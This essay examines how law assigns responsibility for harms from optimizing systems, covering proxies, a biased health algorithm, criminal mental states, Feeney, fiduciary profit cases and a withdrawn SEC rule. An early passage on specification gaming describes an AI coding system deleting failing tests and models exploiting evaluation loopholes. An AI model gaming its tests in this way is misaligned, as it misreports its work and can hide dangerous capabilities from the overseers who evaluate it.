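# Legal responsibility for harm that optimization causes without human intent

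## How optimization can harm people when nobody means it to

Optimization is a search for whatever scores highest on a chosen quantity. Companies use it to decide which videos to show, which hotels to list first, which job applicants to pass to a recruiter and how a chatbot should phrase its answers. Several fields of law apply to the harm these systems do, including trusts, consumer protection, discrimination and negligence, and most of their rules are older than the software. Many of those rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. They are awkward to apply to optimization because a system can steadily harm the people it serves while everyone who built it was pursuing something else, usually sales or clicks.

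A system's *objective* is the quantity that engineers train or set it to maximize, such as watch time or the reward score in a chatbot's training. People choose the objective before any learning starts, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) builds a theory of responsibility on this point. Computers can rarely count what people want from a system, so engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, such as minutes watched for enjoyment. A proxy can track the real aim well enough in ordinary data but stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for the proxy alone.

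*Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a programmer tells a coding system to make every test pass, and the system deletes the tests that fail. When a model games the reward or score that developers use to train or test it, this is usually called *reward hacking*. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations in this way, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release.

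A better objective helps, but *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that in any setting as complicated as the real world, it may be impossible to define one that rules out all unwanted behaviour. The paper notes that the law has long had the same problem with human agents. Someone who asks an assistant to send a document overnight seldom names the courier, so the law gives the assistant "implied authority" to do whatever they could reasonably understand the job to require. The law can also hold a human assistant liable for exceeding that authority, which gives them a reason to stay within it, but software faces no such liability.

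### A feed that ranks by minutes

The owner of a social media feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos, might set it to rank items by expected minutes of viewing. Item X holds users for 12 minutes, but they rate it −1 when the owner's staff later ask them about it. Item Y holds them for 8 minutes, and they rate it +2. The programmers wrote nothing about harm into the formula, but the ranker will always choose X over Y because the formula leaves out the ratings.

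Over a thousand viewings, showing X instead of Y gains the owner 4,000 minutes and costs users 3,000 rating points (from +2,000 down to −1,000). Putting the ratings into the formula does not by itself cure this. Suppose the score becomes minutes plus *w* times the rating, where *w* is a weight that the owner picks. X then scores 12 − *w* and Y scores 8 + 2*w*, so Y comes first only if

8 + 2*w* > 12 − *w*, that is, *w* > 4/3.

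If an owner sets *w* to 1, the objective includes users' regret, but the owner still shows X because it scores 11 and the alternative scores 10. Somebody has to choose *w*, the number of minutes a rating point is worth, and an owner who never considers it has in effect set it to zero.

Nobody in the example has to intend harm. The owner aimed to increase viewing minutes, and the harm is that users spend time they wish they had back. The example so far leaves open what the owner knew, and the ranker would behave identically however much that was. A quick check might not have exposed the problem, because long viewing may well go with good ratings across the whole catalogue. But the ranker picks only from the top of the list, where the items that hold people without pleasing them collect.

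### Cost in place of illness

A proxy caused measurable harm of this kind in American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

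Obermeyer and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with data on the patients' later health. Their main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care in the coming year. The health system used that prediction as a measure of medical need. It automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

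The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers link to obstacles to getting care and strained relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected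 group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also isolated the cause by training three new predictors that differed only in the quantity to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The last predictor was worse at identifying high-cost patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the first. Doctors helped decide who entered the programme, but their review did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random at each score level.

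The paper describes the bias as inadvertent and its mechanism as worrying, because reasonable choices can produce it. Cost was the industry's normal target, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation at a single health system, but the national replication makes the underlying gap hard to dismiss as local. It also establishes a date after which the manufacturer knew what its proxy did.

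### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers rank a person's state of mind when causing harm by how blameworthy it is. The best-known American ranking is in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, issued in 1962. England (2022) writes in *Stated Culpability Requirements* that the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its culpability provisions. The Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no settled meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. The first four definitions below paraphrase the text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*. The last row covers liability that requires none of these states of mind.

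| Mental state | What it takes | The feed's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants users to feel worse, because unhappy users buy more of what an advertiser sells |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has read the ratings, knows X will leave viewers worse off, and keeps the formula |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Hears an analyst warn that people may regret the stickiest items, skips the survey and launches |
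| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never thinks of it, though any competent team would have asked users |
| Strict liability | No state of mind at all | Took every sensible precaution, and X harmed users anyway |

The formula, the minutes and the ratings are the same in every row. Only facts about the people differ, and these can change over time even if the software doesn't. An owner who carelessly launches the feed in March, reads the first survey in June and leaves it running has moved from negligence to knowledge.

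Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Where a crime requires a person to know that some fact exists, it is enough that they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe otherwise. An owner who strongly suspects what is in an unopened survey therefore gains little by leaving it unopened. When a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough.

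The knowledge standard is harder to apply when a system has many users. An owner with ten million users can be practically certain that X will harm some of them without being certain that it will harm any particular one. Whether that counts as knowledge depends a good deal on whether a rule describes the result as harm to a particular user or as harm to users in general.

The Code deals with crimes, but most disputes about optimization are civil. Civil courts use many of the same terms but define them differently. Negligence in a civil suit means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, whereas the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care. American tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, also commonly treats substantial certainty of harm as a form of intent, so an owner can have intended a harm under tort law but only known of it under the Code.

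### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters most for optimization, and the best-known American ruling on it concerns a ranked list. Massachusetts ranked people who had passed a civil service examination by score, but placed every veteran above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a state employee for twelve years, got the second-highest score on a 1971 examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. On a 1973 list she ranked below twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Feeney sued, alleging that the preference denied women the equal protection of the laws under the Fourteenth Amendment. A three-judge federal trial court agreed and barred the state from applying the preference. It reasoned that the consequences for women were too inevitable to have been unintended.

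In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that the legislature must have known that most veterans are men, and that it would be "disingenuous" to call the effect on women unforeseeable. But he held that discriminatory purpose means a decision-maker chose or reaffirmed its course "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" the harm to the group. On the ladder, this test requires purpose, and even near-certain knowledge is not enough. An inevitable impact can still be evidence of purpose. Stewart wrote that an impact with no plausible neutral explanation would itself show the real aim, but here the wish to reward veterans explained the list, which also disadvantaged many men.

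Stewart defended the strict test on the grounds that most laws burden some groups more than others and that weighing such effects is a job for legislatures. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. According to the encyclopedia entry *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney 442 U.S. 256 (1979)*, Marshall objected that the harm to women was inevitable and that the state had less harmful means available. Most other states used a milder formula, usually five or ten extra points on the examination, which is the same fix as choosing a moderate weight in the feed. *Intent & Equal Protection* (Weinzweig, 1983) argued that the ruling had left the intent standard virtually useless for detecting race and sex discrimination. The criticism has force because any decision-maker with a respectable goal can pass the test, however unequal the results.

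Side effects of optimization usually fall on the "in spite of" side because they add nothing to the score. If users loved X and it still held them for 12 minutes, the owner would show it just as readily, so users' regret is not part of the reason for choosing it. An owner who reads the ratings and keeps the formula has, in Stewart's term, reaffirmed it with full knowledge, but still for the sake of the minutes. If the bias in the health algorithm was inadvertent, the manufacturer was not even acting "in spite of" it before the researchers called, since nobody acts in spite of an effect they have not noticed.

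But if the owner learns that anxious people scroll for longer and tells the staff to find items that make them anxious, the harm is itself the means, and it is fair to say the owner chose those items "because of" it. Machine learning creates a harder case when training leads the ranker to favour upsetting items because they hold attention, and no employee notices. The items' effect on people causes them to rank high, but no person ever had that as a reason, and *Feeney* concerns the reasons of a decision-maker.

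*Feeney* interprets a constitutional limit on government, and legislatures can still write a different test into a statute. Later in 1979, in *Board of Education v. Harris*, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a federal school-aid statute as setting a standard of discriminatory impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, rather than intent. The parties in Feeney's case assumed that she could not rely on a statutory impact test, because the main federal statute on job discrimination exempts veterans' preferences.

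### Liability, penalty and remedy

Intent can matter for one purpose under a statute and not for another. The statute may require a mental state for liability (whether the defendant broke the rule), for the penalty (how severely the state punishes), or for the remedy (what a court orders to compensate people or stop the harm).

The Model Penal Code lets a legislature create offences that need no culpable state of mind, but generally reduces them to "violations", its lowest grade. For some other offences, the grade depends on whether the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires one of these four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but none for violations.

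A statute for the feed could make a similar division. It might forbid rankings that mislead users, whatever the owner knew or intended, reserve large fines for owners who knew, and allow a judge to order a new formula in either case. An owner who did not know that the ranking misled anyone would then be liable and might have to change the ranking, but would escape the large fine. An owner who knew would also face the fine, even without wanting to mislead anyone. In *Feeney*, liability itself required a purpose to disadvantage women. Without that purpose there was no violation, and the trial court's order against the statute could not stand.

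Trustees, a hotel search site, social media companies, a vendor of hiring software and the makers of chatbots have all faced disputes in which someone chose a number to raise, the number went up, and other people say they were worse off as a result. The legal question is what the person or company that chose the number must have wanted, known or overlooked before the law can hold them liable, punish them or make them give something back.

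## Honest trustees who must give up their profits: Boardman v Phipps

English law has long made fiduciaries give up certain gains even when they neither intended nor caused harm. *Fiduciaries* are people legally bound to act for another person's benefit, such as trustees, company directors and solicitors. A fiduciary who profits from that position without the other person's informed consent must hand over the profit, under an order called an *account of profits*. In the best-known modern example, *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the defendants had to give up their profits even though they had made the family that sued them a good deal richer.

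### The takeover of Lester & Harris

Charles Phipps, a manufacturer in Northampton, died in 1944. His will gave his widow £3,000 a year and left the rest of the estate to their children, five-eighteenths to each of three sons and three-eighteenths to a daughter. The estate included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a textile company with factories in Coventry, Nuneaton and Australia.

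By 1956 the three trustees were the widow, who was in her eighties and had dementia; the daughter, Mrs Noble, who left business matters to others; and Wilfred Fox, an accountant, who kept the accounts. Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the sons and chairman of the family's own firm, did most of the work on the shares, though neither was a trustee. That December they went to the Lester & Harris annual meeting as the trust's representatives to complain about the company's poor results, and the directors were hostile to them.

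Boardman concluded that only a controlling stake would solve the problem. Fox ruled out a purchase by the trust "under any circumstances", according to evidence set out in the House of Lords judgment, *Phipps v Boardman* (1966). The will also did not permit such a purchase. Hicks argues in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps* that a court could have lifted that restriction but probably would have refused, because the trust had no money to invest and the company was badly run. Boardman and Tom Phipps therefore decided to bid with their own money.

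They were fairly open about the plan. Boardman wrote to Fox about it and asked him to confirm that it was acceptable given Boardman's own position towards the trust. Fox later testified that he was "only too glad". Mrs Noble at first assumed that the trust would pay. Boardman corrected her, and she did not reply. The Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965) recounts that the two men never consulted the widow and at this stage told the other beneficiaries nothing.

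The purchase took almost two years. In early 1957 Boardman and Tom Phipps offered shareholders £2.25 a share (then written £2 5s) and later £3, which the holders of about 2,900 shares accepted. Neither man was entitled to the list of shareholders, so Boardman used his position as the trust's solicitor to get it. He then negotiated with the company's chairman until October 1958 over a plan to divide its assets, and told him that he was acting for the trust. In these talks he obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the factories and the Australian property. The plan failed, but the chairman then offered to sell. The two men bought 14,567 shares at £4.50 each. They also bought some others at the same price, and the shares whose owners had accepted £3.

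Boardman took over as chairman and sold the Australian business and the Coventry factory. Shareholders received £5.875 a share from the proceeds and kept their shares, so the estate received £47,000 on its 8,000 shares. The two men made £1.375 on each share they had bought for £4.50, not counting what the share was still worth.

Boardman then offered to buy the shares of Tom's brother, John Phipps. John began asking questions, and in 1962 he sued Boardman and Tom for five-eighteenths of their profit. He did not allege dishonesty. The trial judge, Richard Wilberforce, ruled for John, the Court of Appeal agreed unanimously, and the House of Lords upheld the judgment by three votes to two.

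### Why they had to pay

The majority held that the two men were fiduciaries because they had acted for the trust, although the judges disagreed about which of their dealings made them so. That work had given the men the chance to buy the shares and the information that made the shares look like a bargain. Lord Cohen, in the majority, also saw a possible conflict of interest. If the trustees had asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, he could not have given unbiased advice, because he wanted the shares himself.

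Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn dissented. Upjohn thought a conflict should count only if a reasonable person who knew the facts would see a real possibility of one. He saw none here, since the trust could not buy the shares and did not want them. Dilhorne set out Fox's evidence at length. When Fox was asked how he would have reacted if the buyers had said they were acting for the trustees, he answered, "They were not doing it for the trustees; that was the whole point."

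It is hard to say what either man should have done differently, other than obtain proper consent. The law requires fully informed consent from those to whom the fiduciary owes loyalty, and Fox's enthusiasm was not enough. One of his fellow trustees could not understand the plan, and the other had barely followed it.

John accepted that Boardman and Tom Phipps deserved generous pay for their work, and Wilberforce ordered a liberal allowance for it before the profit was divided. The courts also declared that the two men held five-eighteenths of their shares on *constructive trust*, meaning that the law treated those shares as John's property. Hicks confirmed this from the printed case papers, which other scholars had thought lost, and found that John settled for his part of the net profit in money.

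The defendants aimed to make money for themselves and for the trust, and did both. They knew they were buying on their own account and told Fox so. None of this affected their liability. According to *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025), the case confirmed that a fiduciary must account for a profit even if they acted in good faith, caused no loss, benefited the other side and earned the money through their own work and investment.

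### The two rules and the reasons for them

The decision rests on two rules that follow from the *duty of loyalty*, a fiduciary's duty not to let their own or anyone else's interests compete with the beneficiary's. Under the *no-conflict rule*, a fiduciary may not act where that duty and a personal interest could conflict. Under the *no-profit rule*, a fiduciary may not keep a gain made from the position. A fiduciary may do either with informed consent.

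*Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie* (1854) is the standard authority on conflicts of interest. A railway company ordered iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the company's chairman was a partner. He stood to gain from a high price when his duty to the company was to get the lowest one. The House of Lords held that the firm could not enforce the contract. The rule, as Lord Cranworth stated it, covers any personal interest that "possibly may conflict" with the duty, so the company did not have to prove that the chairman had pushed up the price.

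The no-profit rule goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. The trustee then took the lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, found no fraud but ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits. King conceded that it might seem hard that the trustee should be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but said the consequences of a looser rule were obvious. He did not spell them out, but presumably a trustee who could take a lease after a refusal would have less reason to try hard for a renewal, and a court could seldom tell how hard he had tried.

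In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), the House of Lords applied the rule to company directors. Regal owned a cinema and wanted leases on two more through a subsidiary that needed £5,000 of capital. Regal could afford only £2,000, so its directors and some associates put up the rest. They soon sold their shares at a profit of about £2.80 per share, and Regal, by then under new owners, sued. The company lost in both lower courts but won in the Lords, even though it could not have bought the shares itself. The new owners in effect recovered part of the price they had paid for the business. That outcome is hard to defend as fair to both parties and makes sense mainly as a warning to other directors.

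### A request to relax the rule

In 2025 three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to overrule *Regal* and *Boardman*. Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Benjamin Marson had held senior posts with companies that were recovering assets for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire. They fell out with the companies, criticized the companies to the family, resigned and took over the work, using confidential information. The trial judge found that they had acted in bad faith. She ordered them to pay $134 million, which was their net profit of roughly $179 million less a 25% allowance for work and skill.

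The three men argued for a "but for" test, under which fiduciaries would owe only the profit they would not have made without the breach. They claimed they could have resigned earlier, won the same contract honestly and owed nothing. Failing that, they wanted to keep half the profits, because the trial judge had found that without a breach the two sides would probably have agreed to an equal split. They called the existing rule old-fashioned, unpredictable and sometimes too harsh, and pointed out that courts already use a "but for" test when a fiduciary has to compensate someone for a loss.

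In *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), all seven justices of the UK Supreme Court rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, said that the profit belongs to the principal, the person or company the fiduciary serves, from the moment it arises. An account of profits therefore resembles collecting a debt, and it makes no difference what would have happened otherwise. He also relied on deterrence, because people still give in to temptation, and a fiduciary who might keep the money by arguing about hypothetical events would have less reason to ask for consent first. He thought the allowance for work was enough to prevent undue harshness. Lady Rose added that Parliament had written the directors' rules into the Companies Act 2006, so any change was a matter for Parliament.

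Wilde thinks the court dealt properly with the argument that a fiduciary *could* have made the money lawfully, but not with the claim to half the profit, which rested on a finding about what probably *would* have happened. The first argument is a weak excuse, much as an attacker gains nothing by saying the victim might have consented if asked. If the second had succeeded, the men would have kept about $89 million instead of $45 million. Wilde's criticism is a good one. Such claims are usually excluded partly because the fiduciary tends to hold the evidence, but here a judge had already heard it and made a finding. Lord Leggatt did address the point. He held that a "but for" test was already part of the law, but that the right comparison was with men who resigned and left the opportunity alone, and who would therefore have earned nothing from it.

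Leggatt was also the justice most troubled by *Boardman*. He could find no principle or policy in the earlier speeches to justify liability where fiduciaries act honestly, make a profit for their principal that was otherwise out of reach, and have to invest their own money to do it. He quoted the American trust scholar John Langbein, who objected that under the rule trustees must not create value for a beneficiary if they might benefit too. Leggatt wrote that a case with those features would have deserved "serious consideration", but this one had none of them. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the ruling, considers it highly unlikely that the court would overrule *Boardman* even then. It also criticizes the allowance, which has no clear basis and gives little guidance for future cases. The allowance is at the trial judge's discretion, and it was worth some $45 million to these defendants.

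### Where loyalty stops

These rules bind only people who have taken on the role of fiduciary. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, a 1996 case about a solicitor, Lord Justice Millett defined a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. The undertaking can be informal, as Boardman's was, but it must exist. A shopkeeper who stocks the brands with the best margins has not promised to shop on the customer's behalf. The owner of a social media feed that ranks posts by viewing time can also say it has made no such promise, unless it has told users that it chooses posts for their benefit. An investment adviser does give such an undertaking, but lawyers disagree about whether the developer of a chatbot has.

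Informed consent would have protected the defendants in all of these cases. Regal's directors, for example, could have asked the shareholders to approve their purchase. Consent is informed only if the fiduciary discloses the personal interest and what it might mean for the other person. A general notice that conflicts may arise is unlikely to be enough.

American company law is far more lenient towards directors who fail to notice wrongdoing. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders alleged that its directors should have caught the problem. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that only a sustained or systematic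 failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith needed to hold directors liable.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit. It held that directors are liable only if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously failed to monitor the one they had, and in either case knew they were not doing their job. The court treated this as a breach of loyalty that requires knowledge, so careless oversight is not enough.

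Delaware is also strict with directors who take a company's opportunities for themselves, so the main contrast is between profiting from a position and failing to monitor the company. If a company's ranking formula harms its users, directors who received regular reports that missed the harm would probably win if shareholders sued them. The users cannot bring this claim, because directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders.

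### When a program makes the choice

Neither *Boardman* nor *Rukhadze* involved software, so this example is hypothetical. A professional trust company uses a program to place its clients' spare cash with banks, some of which pay the company a commission. Its engineers trained the program to imitate employees' past deposits. The program has learned to favour the banks that pay commission, although nobody gave it any information about commission, and no employee reviews its choices. It deposits one trust's £10 million with Bank B, which pays 3.8% interest and gives the company another 0.3%, instead of Bank A, which pays 4% interest and no commission. In a year the trust earns £20,000 less than it would have at Bank A, and the company makes £30,000.

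The no-profit rule applies easily to these facts. Under Lord Briggs's test, a court looks at whether the profit owed its existence to a significant extent to property, information or some other advantage that the fiduciary had through its position. The commission came from depositing the trust's money, and it doesn't matter whether a person chose the bank. Without informed consent, the company would have to hand over the £30,000, unless the trust chose to claim its £20,000 loss instead. If Bank B had paid 4.1%, the trust would have been £10,000 better off and the company would still owe the £30,000, for the same reason that Boardman had to pay.

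The company also has a conflict of interest, even though no person exercised judgment over the deposit and the program has no interests of its own. The company owes its clients a search for the best deposit, but it earns more when the search goes wrong. In *Blaikie*, the chairman was in that sort of position, and the court did not require proof of what he had been thinking.

The deterrence argument is harder to apply to software, because a commission can tempt the people who choose the training data but not the program. It also gives those people a reason not to check where the money is going, which is close to the worry in *Keech*. But if the company could show that no employee knew of the pattern or could have found it, there would be little conduct left to deter. Robert Stevens, a legal scholar at Oxford, raised a similar objection to *Rukhadze* when he asked what Briggs would want the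 rule to be if it provably had no effect on how fiduciaries behave. Stevens thinks the duty to hand over the profit does not arise from a breach. His view is a firmer basis for applying the rule to software, because it does not depend on anyone having been tempted.

Software might also make "what if" questions easier to answer. The company could retrain its program without the tainted deposits and measure how the program's choices change, much as researchers trained new versions of the hospital algorithm on different targets. A court would want an independent expert to run the test, because the company holds the data. Under the majority's reasoning in *Rukhadze*, though, even a reliable answer would not reduce what the company owes.

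Gains from what a program has learned are more difficult. Suppose the company trains its program on the records of 5,000 trusts and makes £1 million by selling it to other firms. *Boardman* suggests that the company would be liable, since Boardman too profited from information he had obtained while acting for a trust. But his information came through a single trust, whereas here each trust supplied only a small part of the data and the engineers did much of the work. An equal split would give each trust £200 before any allowance for the engineering, but the cases don't establish that an equal split is right. Briggs's broader wording, which covers profits "otherwise sufficiently connected with" the relationship, would not help a judge much in calculating the amounts.

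If Bank B paid no commission and the program chose it anyway, the trust would lose the same £20,000, but the company would have no profit to hand over and no interest at odds with its duty. Millett wrote in *Mothew* that "mere incompetence is not enough" for disloyalty, so the trust would have to prove that the company had been careless.

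## The withdrawn SEC rule on investment software that favours the firm

A court that orders an account of profits acts after the fiduciary has made the money. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the investment industry, tried to address a similar problem at an earlier stage by making firms look for conflicts of interest in their software. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed parallel rules for investment advisers and for broker-dealers, the firms that carry out customers' trades.

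The proposal covered firms whose software put the firm's interests ahead of investors', whether "intentionally or unintentionally". In one example, a firm automatically generates recommendations and sends them through a chatbot, phone notifications and an automated portfolio service. The algorithm favours investments that earn the firm more, either because it drifted that way or because its training data was biased from the start, and the advice quickly reaches many customers.

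The SEC never adopted the rule. Older law still applies, and an adviser can breach it with little intent, but it gives firms much less guidance than the rule would have on what to do with their software.

### What firms would have had to do

The SEC defined the covered technology as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition covered both neural networks and simple financial models in a spreadsheet. The duties applied only where a firm used the technology in dealing with investors, for example to advise them, manage their accounts or send them messages. The rule did not cover software for settling trades or a basic chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours.

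Under the rule, a conflict of interest existed whenever the technology took into account any interest of the firm or its staff, however little weight it gave that interest. These interests included profit on a product and indirect revenue, such as that from more frequent trading. The SEC defined conflicts more broadly than the ones firms would have to remedy. If one factor among thousands favours the firm, finding out whether that factor changes the results may require a test.

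A firm that found a conflict then had to decide whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors'. The SEC gave the example of a program that tells clients to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only once they have withdrawn a certain amount of money that earns the firm fees. This is a conflict because the trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue. The firm could still reasonably leave the program unchanged if the message mainly stopped clients from overreacting. By contrast, a program that screened out good investments because their fees were too small would put the adviser first.

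Firms had to test the technology before first using it, before any material modification, and periodically after that, at intervals they could choose. The periodic tests were the safeguard against drift, which happens when a model processes data unlike its training data. Constant re-optimization can then magnify a small bias. Drift alone did not count as a material modification, so a firm that knew its model was prone to drift might have to test it more often. The SEC suggested A/B testing, here comparing a program's results with and without a suspect factor. It also expected tests to reveal old sales practices that a program had copied. Such a test could have revealed that the trust company's deposit program had learned, by imitating employees, to favour banks that pay commission.

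If a conflict did put the firm's interest ahead of investors', the firm had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. Suppose a robo-adviser, an automated service that builds and manages portfolios, steers clients into the firm's own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that identifies its own funds, or neutralize it by keeping the data and giving more weight to cost and returns until the firm's interest no longer swayed the choice. Replacing the data with a proxy did neither, and telling investors about the conflict was not enough by itself.

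The rule would have required a firm to act promptly once it determined, or "reasonably should have determined", that a conflict put the firm's interests first. This standard is close to negligence. A firm that tested with reasonable care and still missed a well-hidden drift would probably have had a defence. Failing to understand its own model would not have been a defence, because the SEC wrote that a lack of visibility into a technology did not excuse a firm from the rule.

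### An app that tunes its notifications

Suppose a broker charges its users no commission, but trading firms pay it 40 cents for each order it sends them. A program picks which notification to send, and the broker's engineers train it to maximize the number of trades. It has three messages to choose from, with these average results for every 100 sent:

| Message | Extra trades | Broker earns | Users gain or lose |
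|---|---|---|---|
| A: "This stock is up 9% today" | 5 | $2.00 | −$10.00 |
| B: "Your savings plan is due for a review" | 1 | $0.40 | +$1.00 |
| C: "Other people are buying this fund" | 10 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |

The program sends message C. Over a million messages, the broker earns $40,000 and users lose $10,000, whereas with B the broker would have earned $4,000 and users would have gained $10,000. Nobody put revenue into the program's objective, but the broker earns more when people trade more, so the proposal would have treated this as a conflict of interest. A trial that sent each message to a random group of users would show that C leaves them worse off than B, and the broker would have had to address the conflict.

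The broker could eliminate the conflict by no longer training the program on trades, or on close substitutes such as taps on the "buy" button. It could neutralize the conflict by scoring each message as its revenue plus a weight times users' gains, much as the feed's owner could add ratings to minutes. With a weight of 1, A, B and C score −8, 1.4 and 3. A, the most harmful message, now scores far below the others, but the program still sends C, and B ranks first only if the weight is above 1.8.

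The SEC judged neutralization by its result, so a counterweight was enough only if the messages users received no longer put the broker first. A broker that checked only whether A had disappeared would wrongly conclude that a weight of 1 had worked.

Suppose the engineers train the program on how many people open the messages. People open messages about options, a risky product that earns the broker more, so the program sends more and more of them. No employee planned the extra revenue, which is a side effect of aiming for opened messages. The SEC's drift example suggests that it wanted to cover cases like this, and the SEC told firms to look for factors that act as proxies for their interests. But the draft rule defined a conflict by what the technology "takes into consideration", and a count of opened messages is not obviously an interest of the broker. A court would have had to decide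 whether the definition covered this case.

### Objections and withdrawal

The commissioners voted three to two to issue the proposal. The dissenters, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to its breadth, as did much of the industry. Its definition included spreadsheets, and therefore a large part of what any financial firm does, and a firm would have had to identify and document even conflicts that harmed no one. The SEC seems to have seen this problem, since it asked whether to exclude very large datasets that a firm had no reason to think favoured it, such as all the books in English.

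Critics also complained about the cost of complying. Firms would have had to keep records of each technology, each test and each time they overrode or switched off a program, and to review their procedures every year. The SEC rejected an exemption for small firms. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to "broad and prescriptive" burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

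Critics also objected that the rule did not let firms rely on disclosure. American securities law has long allowed an adviser to keep many conflicts of interest if clients consent after a full explanation. Critics saw no reason to treat a conflict more harshly because it arises in software.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, defended the proposal in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. He argued that if a firm includes its own interest in what it optimizes, conflicts can spread efficiently across its whole investor base. The SEC added that a conflict could spread faster than a firm could disclose it, and that disclosure helps little when the problem lies in human psychology rather than a lack of information.

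The objection that the rule was too broad is a good one against the duties to identify and record conflicts. It has less force against the duty to cure them, which applied only when the firm benefited at investors' expense. The argument for relying on disclosure is weaker, because a firm cannot disclose a bias it has not found. Disclosure therefore still requires some duty to test, although that duty could have been much narrower than the one the SEC drafted.

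In 2024 the SEC put a revised version on its agenda but never issued it. After the change of administration, the commission withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 along with 13 others. It stated in its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it decided to regulate any of these areas.

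Since then the SEC has mostly approached the subject through examinations, in which its staff check whether firms follow existing law. Its priorities for fiscal 2026 kept the focus on advisers' fiduciary duties and gave more attention to AI (Goodwin, *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The priorities for fiscal 2027 include conflicts over fees and threats from "super intelligence" (Almazora, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, 2026). An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence in general (Hunter, *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, 2026).

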